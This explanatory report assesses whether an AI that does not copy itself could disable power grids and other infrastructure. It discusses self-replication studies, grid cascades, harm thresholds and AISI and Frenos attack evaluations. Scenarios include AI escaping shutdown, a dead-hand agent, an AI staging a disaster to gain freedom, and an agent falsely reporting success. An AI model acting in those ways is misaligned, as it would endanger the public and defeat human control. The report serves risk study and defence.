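# Catastrophic risk from AI that disables power, communications and other critical infrastructure without replicating itself

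## What a non-replicating AI is and what infrastructure it could disable

A non-replicating AI is one that does not copy itself onto other computers and run there. It runs only on the machines its operator uses to run it, so the operator can in principle stop it by shutting those machines down. Critical infrastructure means services such as electricity, water, communications, payments and fuel, whose loss quickly endangers life or stops most economic activity. The question is whether an AI that somebody can switch off could still do catastrophic harm by disabling these services.

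Researchers who study loss of control over AI often have in mind a system that is already out of reach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The obvious way for an AI to reach that point is to copy itself. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), shutting down servers stops working as a safeguard once an AI can replicate reliably. A non-replicating AI lacks this protection against shutdown. Operators do pause their own systems. OpenAI, for example, has paused internal training when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But pausing its own training is easier for a company than noticing and stopping an attack in progress, because the company already knows what it needs to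 pause.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into three stages, which are the use of an AI system, the initial harm and the later impact. In its example of an attack on infrastructure, the use is an AI helping the attackers, the initial harm is equipment that goes offline or breaks, and the impact is lost lives and economic damage. Switching off the AI ends only the first stage, and does not restart a power station or supply water to a city while the station is down. The harm a non-replicating AI could do therefore depends on how much it does before its operator switches it off, and on how long the damage lasts.

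All this assumes that the operator wants to stop the AI. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) discusses agents that states would build to plan and carry out cyber operations without human help. If the operator is the attacker, an off switch doesn't protect anyone else, at least while the attack is going as intended. The paper's remedies include non-digital backups for infrastructure, which work regardless of who controls the off switch.

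### Self-replication and its look-alikes

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights, which its developer sets by training. Running the model requires suitable computers and software. A model that acts as well as answers also needs a harness, the program through which it issues commands and reads the results. An AI self-replicates when it copies its weights to another computer and starts a working copy there without permission. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication similarly, as an agent reproducing its weights, application code and runtime environment on other machines without human supervision.

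Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, divide self-replication into three steps. The agent must break into a target machine, copy its weights and harness there, and get the copy running. In their tests, several models whose weights anyone can download completed all three steps. They also distinguish this capability from propensity, meaning whether a system would try. Once a system has replicated, defenders can't contain it at a single point because they must disable every copy.

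Models that customers reach only through a developer's interface, such as Claude and GPT, cannot transfer their own weights. In tests by Air and colleagues, these models installed a different, downloadable model on the machine they had broken into. This is not strictly self-replication, because the model that broke in did not copy itself. For a defender, though, the result is nearly the same, because a working AI is now running on a machine that the original operator does not control. Such an attack is therefore better grouped with self-replication.

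An operator can run thousands of instances of one model at the same time without the model replicating itself. Each instance is a separate run of the same weights on machines the operator owns or rents. A thousand instances can work on a thousand targets in parallel, so the number of instances greatly affects how much harm an AI could do in an hour. Whoever started the instances can still stop them. If a developer has published the weights, the operator is whoever runs a given copy. There may then be thousands of operators and no single way to stop every copy, though each copy is still where a person put it.

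New instances of an AI count as replication if they are made without permission, and permission can be vague. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that an AI with access to cloud computing has opportunities relevant to replication, such as creating new computing resources. For example, an operator may let an agent rent more servers when it is busy. If the agent rents servers to survive a shutdown instead, it has gone beyond what the operator allowed, though the technical steps may look identical.

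An AI could also write ordinary malware that spreads by itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) defines a worm as malicious software that moves from one computer to another without the attacker having to compromise each one separately. A worm copies itself, but it need not contain the weights of the AI that wrote it, and the worms that Halstead and Righetti study cannot rework their own code after release. Switching off the AI would not stop a worm already in circulation. WannaCry, a worm that people released in 2017, stopped after seven hours because its code happened to contain a kill switch. If a non-replicating AI released a worm without a kill switch, the worm would keep spreading until defenders had cleaned and repaired the affected machines.

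Air and colleagues mention an intermediate case but set it aside. In 2024 researchers demonstrated a piece of text that spreads between applications built on language models, because each model that reads the text follows its instructions and passes it on. No model's weights are copied, and the models that spread the text are authorised ones that other people are running for ordinary purposes.

### How a power grid works and how it fails

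Most other services depend on electricity from the power grid. Power stations generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and distribution lines bring it to homes and businesses. Substations join these parts and hold the transformers that change the voltage and the switches that connect and disconnect lines. Knake (2017), in a planning memo for the Council on Foreign Relations, put the American system at 200,000 miles of high-voltage line, 55,000 substations and 5.5 million miles of distribution line. The danger is that a few failures can cause many more, since an attacker who had to disable those parts one at a time would not get far.

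A grid's wires store almost no energy, so supply must match demand from second to second. The frequency of the alternating current, normally 50 or 60 cycles a second depending on the country, shows whether they match. If customers draw more power than the stations produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and if they draw less, it rises. Operators keep reserve generation ready and forecast demand from minutes to days ahead. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* lists demand forecasting among the industry's uses of AI.

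Too much current overheats lines and transformers, and running far from the normal frequency can damage generators. Protective devices therefore disconnect equipment under stress automatically, often within a fraction of a second. This is usually the right response, because a transformer disconnected in good condition can return to service the same day, while a burnt-out one may take many months to replace. But disconnection shifts the stress to other equipment. When a line disconnects, its power immediately shifts to the remaining lines, which overload and disconnect too if they were already near their limits. When a large generator disconnects, the frequency falls, which may cause other generators to disconnect.

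In a cascading failure, the loss of one part of the grid overloads other parts or cuts off their supply, so they fail too. Engineers defend against this by running the grid with enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any single large component, and by automatically cutting off some customers when the frequency falls too far. These defences work well against isolated faults. Several large losses at once may exceed what the designers planned for, and an attacker, unlike a storm, can choose which components to disable and when.

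Many systems can also fail together without one overloading another, because they share a weakness or a component, such as the same faulty software. This is called a common-mode failure. Suppose a control system and its backup each have a one in a thousand chance of failing on a given day. If the causes are independent, both fail on one day in a million. If the cause is a fault in a program they both run, both fail on one day in a thousand, so the backup doesn't help. Instances of a single AI model are especially exposed to this problem because they all share any flaw in its weights, and thousands of them may work for hundreds of otherwise unconnected companies.

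If a cascade shuts down the whole grid, restarting it is difficult because most power stations need outside electricity for their pumps, fans and controls. The restart, called a black start, begins with the few stations that can start without outside power, typically hydroelectric plants or turbines with their own batteries or diesel engines. Operators use these to energise a line to the next station, start that station, and connect enough customers to balance supply and demand. They repeat this until the separate powered sections, called islands, are large enough to join. A mismatch between supply and demand at any step can shut an island down again. How long the restart takes depends largely on whether the equipment is intact.

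### The computers that run physical equipment

An AI can affect a pump or a turbine only through a computer or a person. The computers and controllers that run physical equipment are called operational technology, unlike the office computers that handle email and bills. The most common kind is the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that reads sensors, compares the readings with its settings and acts on the difference, many times a second. Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) describes such controllers as opening valves, spinning turbines and routing power. Water works use them to run pumps, and substations use similar devices to open and close switches.

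An AI's potential to cause this kind of harm depends as much on where it is deployed as on how capable it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlights criticality (the importance of the systems an AI interacts with) and access (the channels through which it can affect the world). A very capable model with no route to operational technology may be less dangerous to a water supply than a mediocre one that a utility has connected to its pumps. The AI also does not need hostile aims to cause harm. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that failures of advanced models could disrupt essential services as organisations embed AI in them.

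When electricity fails, other services fail at different speeds. Traffic signals, lifts, electric trains and most shop tills stop at once. Mobile phone masts with batteries keep running for some hours. Water flows until tanks and towers empty, then stops where pumps have no generators. Filling stations cannot pump their fuel, which matters because hospitals, telephone exchanges and water works with generators need diesel deliveries. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* reports a scenario by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge in which a cyberattack on the north-eastern US grid disrupts water supplies and transport and costs lives.

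Some of these dependencies are circular. Power companies need telephones to coordinate repairs and fuel to move their crews, and both become scarcer as the outage goes on. Other systems are quasi-essential, meaning that people could in principle live without them but other services have come to depend on them. Examples include cloud computing and the timing signal from navigation satellites. Nobody would die directly from the loss of either, but payment systems and telephone networks may stop working without them.

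### Levels of harm

People who write about AI risk use the word "catastrophic" for events of very different sizes. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets one of the lowest thresholds. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

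An AI that attacked a grid on its own could meet this definition. Hackers who used an AI as a tool and supervised it closely would fall outside the cyberattack clause, however much damage they did. The money test is also hard to apply to power cuts. Much of the cost of a blackout is lost output and sales, which may not count as loss of property even though the act includes intangible property.

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses a threshold of $100 billion in economic damage, a hundred times SB 53's $1 billion. The report equates this with a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is 700 million person-days, where a person-day is one person without a service for one day, or about $143 per person-day. At the same rate, SB 53's $1 billion corresponds to seven million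 person-days, or a city of a million people without power for a week. The conversion is rough, since the tenth day without power probably does more harm than the first.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws including SB 53, sets a threshold for harm close to the Californian figures, while its *Preparedness Framework* reserves "severe harm" for something far larger. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts, sets the highest threshold for deaths.

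| Source | Deaths or injuries | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in AGORA | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property |
| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property |
| OpenAI, preparedness framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions |
| GovAI | No figure | $100 billion |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion |

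The deaths and dollar losses in the two columns do not always match. US regulators commonly value a statistical life at a little over $10 million when they weigh the cost of a safety rule. By that measure, 50 deaths come to about half of SB 53's $1 billion, which is a rough match. A million deaths come to about $10 trillion, a hundred times the sum that Saeri and colleagues pair with them. They note that the anchors at each level might not be equivalent, and that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. An expert who gave a high chance of "catastrophe" on this scale may have been thinking of financial losses rather than a million deaths.

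This report distinguishes four levels of harm. A serious incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion, including lost output. A catastrophe kills thousands or costs about $100 billion or more. A society collapses when its country's government and economy can no longer supply food, water and public order to most of its people, and do not recover for years. Extinction is the death of every human being. The US Code, as published by GovInfo, defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, and uses global catastrophic risk to cover events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. One country could collapse without meeting either definition.

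Whether a catastrophe becomes a collapse depends mainly on how long it lasts. A week without power over half a continent would be a catastrophe by any of the monetary thresholds, but most of the equipment might survive, and help could come from outside. A society would collapse only if the outage outlasted its stocks of food, fuel and treated water, and repairs fell behind the damage. Extinction would require much more. Hundreds of millions of people already live without electricity, so losing every power grid at once would not plausibly kill everyone on its own.

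## How an AI could disable infrastructure without copying itself

The argument that an AI with a working off switch could still cause a catastrophe has four premises:

1. An AI gains influence over essential services, either by breaking in or because somebody gave it control.
2. The AI can interrupt those services across a wide area.
3. The interruption continues after the operator has switched the AI off.
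4. An interruption that is wide and long enough is a catastrophe.

Different evidence is relevant to each premise. Tests of AI systems on simulated industrial networks and records of real cyberattacks help show whether an AI could gain influence. Accidents in which one faulty program stopped computers in many countries show how widely an interruption can spread. Restoration records show how long services stay down after the cause is gone. Deaths in past power cuts and studies of outages lasting weeks indicate whether the result would be catastrophic.

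All four premises must hold for the same event, but the evidence for each comes from a different one. Wrecking a single substation causes lasting damage, but only in one place. A faulty update may stop millions of office computers, but technicians can often reverse it within days. If each premise has an even chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the conclusion has a one in sixteen chance.

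A rough calculation shows how much the size of an outage depends on its duration. Let N be the number of people who lose power, t the number of days before the operator switches the AI off, and R the number of days from then until everyone has power again. If power returns at a steady rate, the average person waits R/2 days after the switch-off, so the outage comes to about N × (t + R/2) person-days. GovAI's threshold of 100 million people without power for about a week is 700 million person-days. If 100 million people lose power and the operator switches the AI off after an hour, that hour accounts for about 4 million person-days, less than 1% of the threshold. The outage would reach the threshold only if restoring everyone's power took about two weeks. An off switch therefore helps mainly by limiting how much the AI breaks, and does little to shorten the repairs.

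An AI could cause such an outage by four routes, which differ in who or what has to go wrong.

### Breaking in from outside

An AI could break into a utility's computers and move from there to the operational technology that runs the equipment. If people direct the attack, someone with a motive must first obtain a capable AI. The developer's safeguards against misuse must also fail, unless the attackers have downloaded the weights and removed the safeguards. If the AI picks the target on its own, its training must have produced a system that attacks without instructions, and its operator's monitoring must miss what it is doing. In both cases, the defences of many utilities must fail at about the same time, because the first victims will warn the others.

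Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar, in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, expect states to build these agents for two reasons. States already coerce each other by threatening electricity, fuel and water supplies, so a military agent would probably specialise in attacking them. A state might also want a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy kills its leaders or cuts them off from their networks. Dubber and Lazar think a dead hand would appeal most to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. They also expect rivals to rush these agents into service before testing them fully.

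A dead hand would not need to replicate to avoid being switched off. Its builders would design it to be hard to stop, and it would act just when the people with authority to stop it might be dead. It would need only a well-protected building with its own power supply.

In 2025 Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. Specialised AI tools could already handle most stages of a cyberattack with little or no help, but they were weakest at the last stage, in which the attacker decides what to do with the access and does it. AI agents have since become much better at long tasks, so this gap is probably smaller now. The last stage is especially hard in attacks on infrastructure, because keeping a region's power off takes knowledge of that region's equipment, whereas breaking into a power company's office network takes general computing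 skill.

Dubber and Lazar consider the objection that autonomous agents are too brittle for this work. They answer that network traffic follows well-specified rules, so an agent has less to misinterpret than a drone on a battlefield does. This answer is reasonable for the part of an attack that takes place on a network, but less convincing for machinery, because an agent can send a correctly formed command without knowing how a pump will respond to it.

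How long an attacking AI keeps running depends on how quickly somebody identifies it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times with officials, former officials and analysts. Acting as the US president's senior security advisers, the players responded to a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They did not know who was behind it, and their preferred responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if an AI had escaped control, they wanted China's help to lock down networks.

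In the script, confirmation that AI agents had carried out the attack came a week later. The designers chose that delay, so it isn't evidence of how long a real investigation would take. But people responding to a real attack would face the same difficulty as the players. An off switch is useful only once somebody knows which AI is responsible and who operates it, and a company that runs an AI for millions of customers may not know that one of them is using it to attack a water system.

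### Misusing control that the AI already has

An AI does not need to break in if a utility has already connected it to the equipment. It could then cause harm only if the utility let it act without an independent check, such as a person's approval or a protective device that the AI cannot override. A disgruntled employee could give the AI harmful instructions, or an outsider could hide them in a document that it reads. The AI might also cause harm by pursuing its assigned goal badly.

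Suppose a grid operator asks an AI to reduce the cost of reserve generation. The AI cuts the reserves because this saves money on every ordinary day, and the operator judges it almost entirely on ordinary days. Nothing goes wrong until a large power station disconnects. Then the grid has too little spare generation to stop the frequency from falling, and switching off the AI does not replace the missing power.

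The size of the harm depends on how much equipment the AI controls. An AI that schedules charging for a million electric cars, at about 7 kilowatts each, controls 7 gigawatts, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors. If an error in the schedule made all the cars start or stop charging at once, the grid would have to absorb a sudden change in demand several times larger than the loss of any single reactor. A simple rule that staggers the cars by a few minutes would prevent this, as long as the AI doesn't control the rule.

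Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sorts possible disasters by how advanced the AI is and who is at fault. It lists an accident in critical infrastructure as a risk from narrow AI (AI that is good at a limited range of tasks) and attributes it to human error. It lists the early adoption of untested AI separately, and attributes that to people who knowingly accept a small chance of a large disaster for their own profit. The managers of a utility could belong in either group. Better training may help those who make honest mistakes, but it will do little about those who profit from the risk.

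An AI used by one utility can usually do direct damage only in that utility's area. The disturbance may reach a neighbouring grid, but that grid has its own controls and its own staff, who can send help. A catastrophe would probably require the same AI, or the same mistake, to be present in many companies.

### One error in many installations

If hundreds of utilities install the same model, a flaw in it could disable many of them at once, a common-mode failure, without any hostile intent. This would require the developer to release a model with a serious flaw, the customers' tests to miss it, and some event to trigger it in many places at once. The trigger could be an update that all the utilities receive on the same night, a date that the software handles wrongly, or weather unlike anything in the model's training data.

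When utilities share an AI model, the worst day can be far worse even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose each of 500 utilities has a one in a thousand chance of an AI failure on any day, which averages half a failure a day across all of them. If the failures are independent, the chance that even ten utilities fail on the same day is negligible, and neighbours can lend crews and spare power to any that do. If all the failures come from one shared flaw, all 500 utilities fail together about one day in a thousand, and none has crews or power to lend.

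Real installations would fall between these extremes. Utilities connect the same model to different equipment, with different settings and limits, so a flaw that trips one company's switches may have no effect at another. Some would also install an update later than others. But a flaw can affect companies that never chose the model, if their suppliers of weather forecasts or network equipment use it.

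Switching off the AI works better against an accidental error than against a deliberate attack, because the operators want to fix the problem, nobody is hiding the cause, and they can often go back to the previous version. Accidental errors also tend to make equipment disconnect rather than burn out, because protective devices respond to dangerous conditions whatever the cause. The most likely result is therefore a very wide outage with most of the machinery intact. Whether that becomes a catastrophe depends on how quickly engineers can restart a large area when everyone needs help at once.

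### When switching off the AI stops the service

A service can also stop when the AI has not malfunctioned, if the AI becomes unavailable and nobody can run the service without it. This can happen only if the company no longer has the manual controls and trained staff it used before. The AI could become unavailable because of a court order, the developer's bankruptcy, a fire in a data centre, or a safety pause after the developer finds a dangerous flaw.

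Turchin and Denkenberger describe the same trend in computing generally. Power generation, transport and food production could once continue without computers but are coming to depend on them completely. They warn that if this continues, turning the computers off will leave people without food, heating and medication. Reliance on AI could go further, because AI can replace the people who would otherwise take over when a computer fails. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, notes particular enthusiasm for AI agents, which act on their own and so might replace human workers altogether.

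If the company has kept an older program ready to run, it might end such an outage within hours. If it has to hire and train new controllers, restoring service could take many months, and the few people who know a particular grid well may have retired. Many current uses of AI in power companies would be easy to replace. For example, a utility that lost its AI demand forecast could use the previous week's figures and keep more reserve generation running, at some extra cost.

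Dependence also makes people slower to switch off an AI that is causing harm in some other way. If an AI that balances a country's grid starts to behave strangely, shutting it down may cause a blackout that the AI would never have caused. The operator may therefore wait for better evidence, which gives a faulty or hostile AI more time. People who rely on the service, possibly including the officials who would have to order the shutdown, also have a reason to oppose it.

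The players in the RAND exercise faced a similar problem. According to Smith and colleagues, they wanted to unplug vulnerable infrastructure before the attack reached it, but they did not know which systems were most at risk. They doubted that the government could carry out a targeted shutdown, and they asked about the economic side effects of their emergency measures. Disconnecting a water system to protect it also cuts off the water, unless staff can run the system by hand.

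This is probably the easiest of the four routes to prevent, because dependence builds up visibly over years. Dubber and Lazar recommend that water and energy systems keep the ability to fall back on local human control. They add that many existing systems lack it, largely because of cost or too much confidence in the defences around the network. Staff also need to practise using the manual controls, since people who last ran a plant by hand ten years ago will be slow and make mistakes.

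### What self-replication would add

Self-replication would let an AI persist after its operator shut it down, spread to far more machines than its operator owns, and resist removal. Dubber and Lazar base their argument for catastrophic risk on this ability. They call replication the "decisive differentiator" between a runaway cyber agent and a runaway physical weapon, which eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition. In their view, a lone model in one data centre is as fragile as one of those weapons.

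Dubber and Lazar describe an agent split into parts that run on machines in different regions, with spare copies of each part, so that the remaining machines can replace whatever defenders remove. They accept that slow and unreliable connections between the machines would limit the agent's performance. They argue that defenders could miss the transfer of the agent's large files, because hundreds of gigabytes have left companies unnoticed in several past data thefts, including the one at the American health insurer Anthem.

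An AI that replicates itself would be much harder to remove than one that runs only on its operator's servers, as the measures considered against it show. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a shutdown of the global internet, a specialised AI sent to fight the rogue one, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can damage electronics over a very wide area. The shutdown and the pulse would themselves disable critical infrastructure, and nobody would need to consider either against an AI confined to its operator's servers.

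An AI that does not copy itself can still have some of the scale and persistence that copying would provide. Its operator can run thousands of authorised instances, limited by the computing power the operator can pay for, which is a loose limit for a large company or a state. Removing the AI can also be slow, for example if its operator supports the attack, investigators have not identified the operator, or the public depends on the AI.

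The persistence that copying provides is harder to replace. The closest substitute is damaged equipment, because a burnt-out transformer stays broken whatever happens to the AI. To cause that damage, however, the AI must first get past the grid's protective devices. Another substitute is a process that continues without the AI, such as a cascading failure on a power grid or ordinary malware that the AI wrote. The 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya were each only a few hundred kilobytes long and could not adapt to the systems they encountered, yet Dubber and Lazar put the damage from them at more than $14 billion.

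Restoration can also be slow even when little is broken, because a black start is difficult in itself.

None of these substitutes can react to what the repair crews do. A replicating AI could attack again each time engineers reconnected part of the grid, so R in the earlier calculation would have no upper limit. Once a non-replicating AI's operator has switched it off, the damage it leaves gets no worse while people repair it. The AI must therefore do nearly all its harm before anyone identifies it, and it cannot correct its mistakes afterwards. This makes a catastrophe without replication considerably less likely, but still possible.

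### Would the AI doom itself?

An AI needs electricity, chips that people make, and buildings that people maintain. If it destroyed them, it would soon stop working, so an AI that wanted to keep running would have a strong reason to leave them alone. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, makes this objection in a reply to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has described an AI that kills everyone on Earth within the same second.

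One counterargument is that an AI would still need people to replace the many parts of the power grid that break. The specialised chips that AI runs on also last only about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains, with only a few key companies at each step, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' minds. An AI that killed these people would be risking its future on skills it had never tested.

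AI Impacts considers several ways the AI could get around this problem. It could practise the skills it needs beforehand, but people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than an AI lying about its aims. It could persuade or force the right people to work for it, but it would need all of them, and they live in many countries.

The objection applies even more directly to an attack on electricity. An AI that shut down its own grid could run only until its data centre's backup generators ran out of diesel, usually a few days at most without fresh deliveries, whereas one that killed every engineer might run for months or years on the chips it already had.

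To escape this dependence on humans, AI would have to be what Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra defines this as AI joined to factories, mines and robots so completely that it needs no human labour, physical or mental. Such a system could still repair its surroundings and keep its power plants running if everyone died of a plague, but no AI is close to this today.

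The objection is strong against an AI with long-term goals that considers shutting down every grid in the world, but much weaker against an attack on one region. The mainland United States alone has three power grids that run largely separately, so an AI in a Texan data centre could keep running through a blackout in New York. Some data centres also have their own power stations. A week-long blackout affecting 100 million people would be a catastrophe, but it would not necessarily cut off the AI's power or stop the factories that make its chips.

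The objection also assumes that the AI is trying to survive. If a person directs the attack, the AI only has to follow instructions, and it doesn't need to keep running afterwards because the person can start another copy. But many people who might give such instructions have reasons not to. Criminals usually want money, and a victim without electricity or working banks can't easily pay. Governments fear retaliation and depend on trade. That leaves mainly states that are at war or expect to be, and the few people who want destruction for its own sake. These few have usually lacked the skill for a large attack, so a capable AI would help them most.

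Mistakes need no survival plan either, so the self-defeat objection does not apply to them. But a mistake isn't aimed at the most vulnerable equipment or timed for the coldest week of the year, and grids cope well with isolated faults. An accident is therefore much less likely than an attack to become a catastrophe, unless many installations share the same error.

An AI might also have only short-term goals. Most AI agents work on tasks that take minutes or days and don't require the agent to exist afterwards. AI Impacts accepts that its argument doesn't apply to an AI without long-term goals, but points out that such an AI would have less reason to seek power or kill anyone. That is a good answer to the worry that an AI would plan to kill everyone, but it doesn't help much against harm that is a side effect. For example, an agent told to stop a suspected intrusion might disconnect a control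 centre from its substations and report success.

Finally, an AI that wants to survive might miscalculate. It might disable a grid without foreseeing the effect on its own power supply. This is possible because AI systems have uneven abilities, but it is hard to believe of a system that understands grids well enough to disable one. More plausibly, its attack might spread further than it intended, as some malware released by people has done.

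The AI's own survival matters more as the harm gets larger. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes a RAND project that looked for ways AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. The team concluded that the AI would need four things: extinction as its objective, control of the key physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without people. It would need the last because some people would survive the collapse of society, and the AI would have to keep acting to kill them. The team also found that none of its scenarios could happen by accident.

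A non-replicating AI that depends on the grid fails the test of carrying on without people. But the team deliberately set aside catastrophes and collapses short of extinction, so its conditions don't apply to them. An AI can do everything needed to cause a two-week blackout before its own servers lose power. The online post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI needs robots to rule a world without people, but could kill everyone and itself without them. But its scenario for killing everyone relies on biological and nuclear weapons, which are far more lethal than a power cut.

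### Does the AI have to spread or scheme?

Published arguments differ on what the AI must be able to do. Turchin and Denkenberger divide AI into narrow AI, young AI, which is somewhat above human level and starting to improve itself, and mature AI, which has taken over the world. They expect the danger to peak between the appearance of the first self-improving AI and the time when AI gains global power. They use "catastrophe" only for human extinction or the end of civilisation, both far worse than a widespread blackout.

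Turchin and Denkenberger's main scenario for infrastructure is a computer virus containing narrow AI, which adapts itself to different machines and tricks people into installing it. The AI is copied along with the virus, so the scenario is less relevant to an AI that doesn't replicate. Turchin and Denkenberger think such a virus would not cause extinction if it affected only one domain, such as civilian infrastructure. A global catastrophe would be possible if the viruses' makers designed them to do as much damage as possible, and either many struck together or one reached almost every computer. If the viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies could prepare and people could turn off the most vulnerable systems.

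Turchin and Denkenberger see "not much risk" from a young AI that has turned against its creators but is still in its initial confinement. They allow some exceptions, in which a confined AI could give advice with harmful consequences that nobody foresees, or stage a disaster and then demand its freedom on the grounds that only it can deal with the disaster. The chance of being freed would give even an AI that wants to survive a reason to attack infrastructure, as long as its own servers kept running.

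An AI can be unable to copy itself without being confined, however. Many AI agents now use the internet and operate other people's software while their weights stay on the developer's servers. If the developer protects the weights well, such an agent can't copy itself, but it can still act on equipment thousands of miles away. The low risk that Turchin and Denkenberger assign to a confined AI therefore doesn't apply to such an agent.

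Dubber and Lazar set a lower bar for catastrophe, with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the bottom of their scale. They argue that AI at about the level of 2025, assembled by a state, could do that much damage without being superintelligent. But their argument depends on the agent replicating, and most of their evidence about persistence does not apply if it can't. Their account of why states would build such agents and their case for manual controls do not depend on replication.

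An AI could also help disable infrastructure without scheming or even planning. An attack needs technical skill, a plan, and an understanding of how the victim will respond, but the AI doesn't have to supply all three. People could choose the targets and the timing, hide the operation, and use the AI for technical work that would otherwise take a large team. The AI would not need hostile goals or a wish to survive, so the self-defeat objection would not apply. This kind of attack could also come earlier than one by a scheming AI, because the AI could be less capable.

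The main objection to this argument is that it describes an ordinary cyberattack with better tools. This is partly right, and reassuring, because people who work together leave messages, payments and other traces that police and intelligence agencies know how to look for. A small group can also closely direct only so many agents, which limits how many utilities it could attack at once. Handing more of the planning to the AI loosens that limit but makes the outcome depend more on how well the AI can plan.

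## Tests of what AI systems can do against simulated industrial networks

In October 2026, Frenos, a cybersecurity company, published a study of how well ten AI models can plan attacks on industrial systems such as the software that monitors water treatment. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that three of the models produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts. Frenos did not name the models.

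According to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, Frenos told each model the target, the access the attacker already had, the possible actions and the goal, so the models did not have to find a target or break into it. Each model had to arrange the actions into a sequence, and the researchers checked in a simulation whether that sequence would reach the goal. Most of the individual tests required only a single decision. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* counts 13,884 of these among 16,980 tests, along with 2,520 that required a complete plan and 576 runs in a simulator.

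The success rates for complete plans fell into two widely separated groups. Three frontier models (those among the most capable available) scored 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5%, while the other three scored between 17.9% and 31.9%. The remaining four models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The best foreign one scored 36.2%, and the better of the two American ones scored 5.2%. The low scores could be due to weak planning or to safeguards that make a model refuse such requests, and outsiders who don't know the models' names can't tell which. The difference matters because people who download a model can often remove its safeguards.

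A model with a low success rate can still be useful to an attacker who can test plans in private, because the attacker needs only one plan that works. Frenos separately recorded the share of routes to a goal that a model found at least once, which includes routes the model found in only some of its attempts.

Frenos tested how well models could plan attacks, not whether they could carry them out. The models sometimes left out necessary steps or assumed access they did not have, and the company said the study did not show AI finding targets or carrying out attacks without human direction. Frenos also sells security products to companies that run industrial systems, so it benefits when they are worried. An independent repeat of the study would be valuable, but researchers would need to know which models Frenos tested.

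### The AI Security Institute's test networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether AI models can both plan and carry out a cyberattack. It builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, for the models to attack. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company's office network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and includes an industrial control system. In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network.

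| Date of report | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| 13 April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| 30 April 2026 | Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | None |
| 13 May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| 13 May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
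| 1 December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

The failures on Cooling Tower in April were weak evidence of safety. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview got stuck among the range's office computers. Its failure therefore showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 also failed on the office computers. By mid-May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete Cooling Tower. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds in three of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

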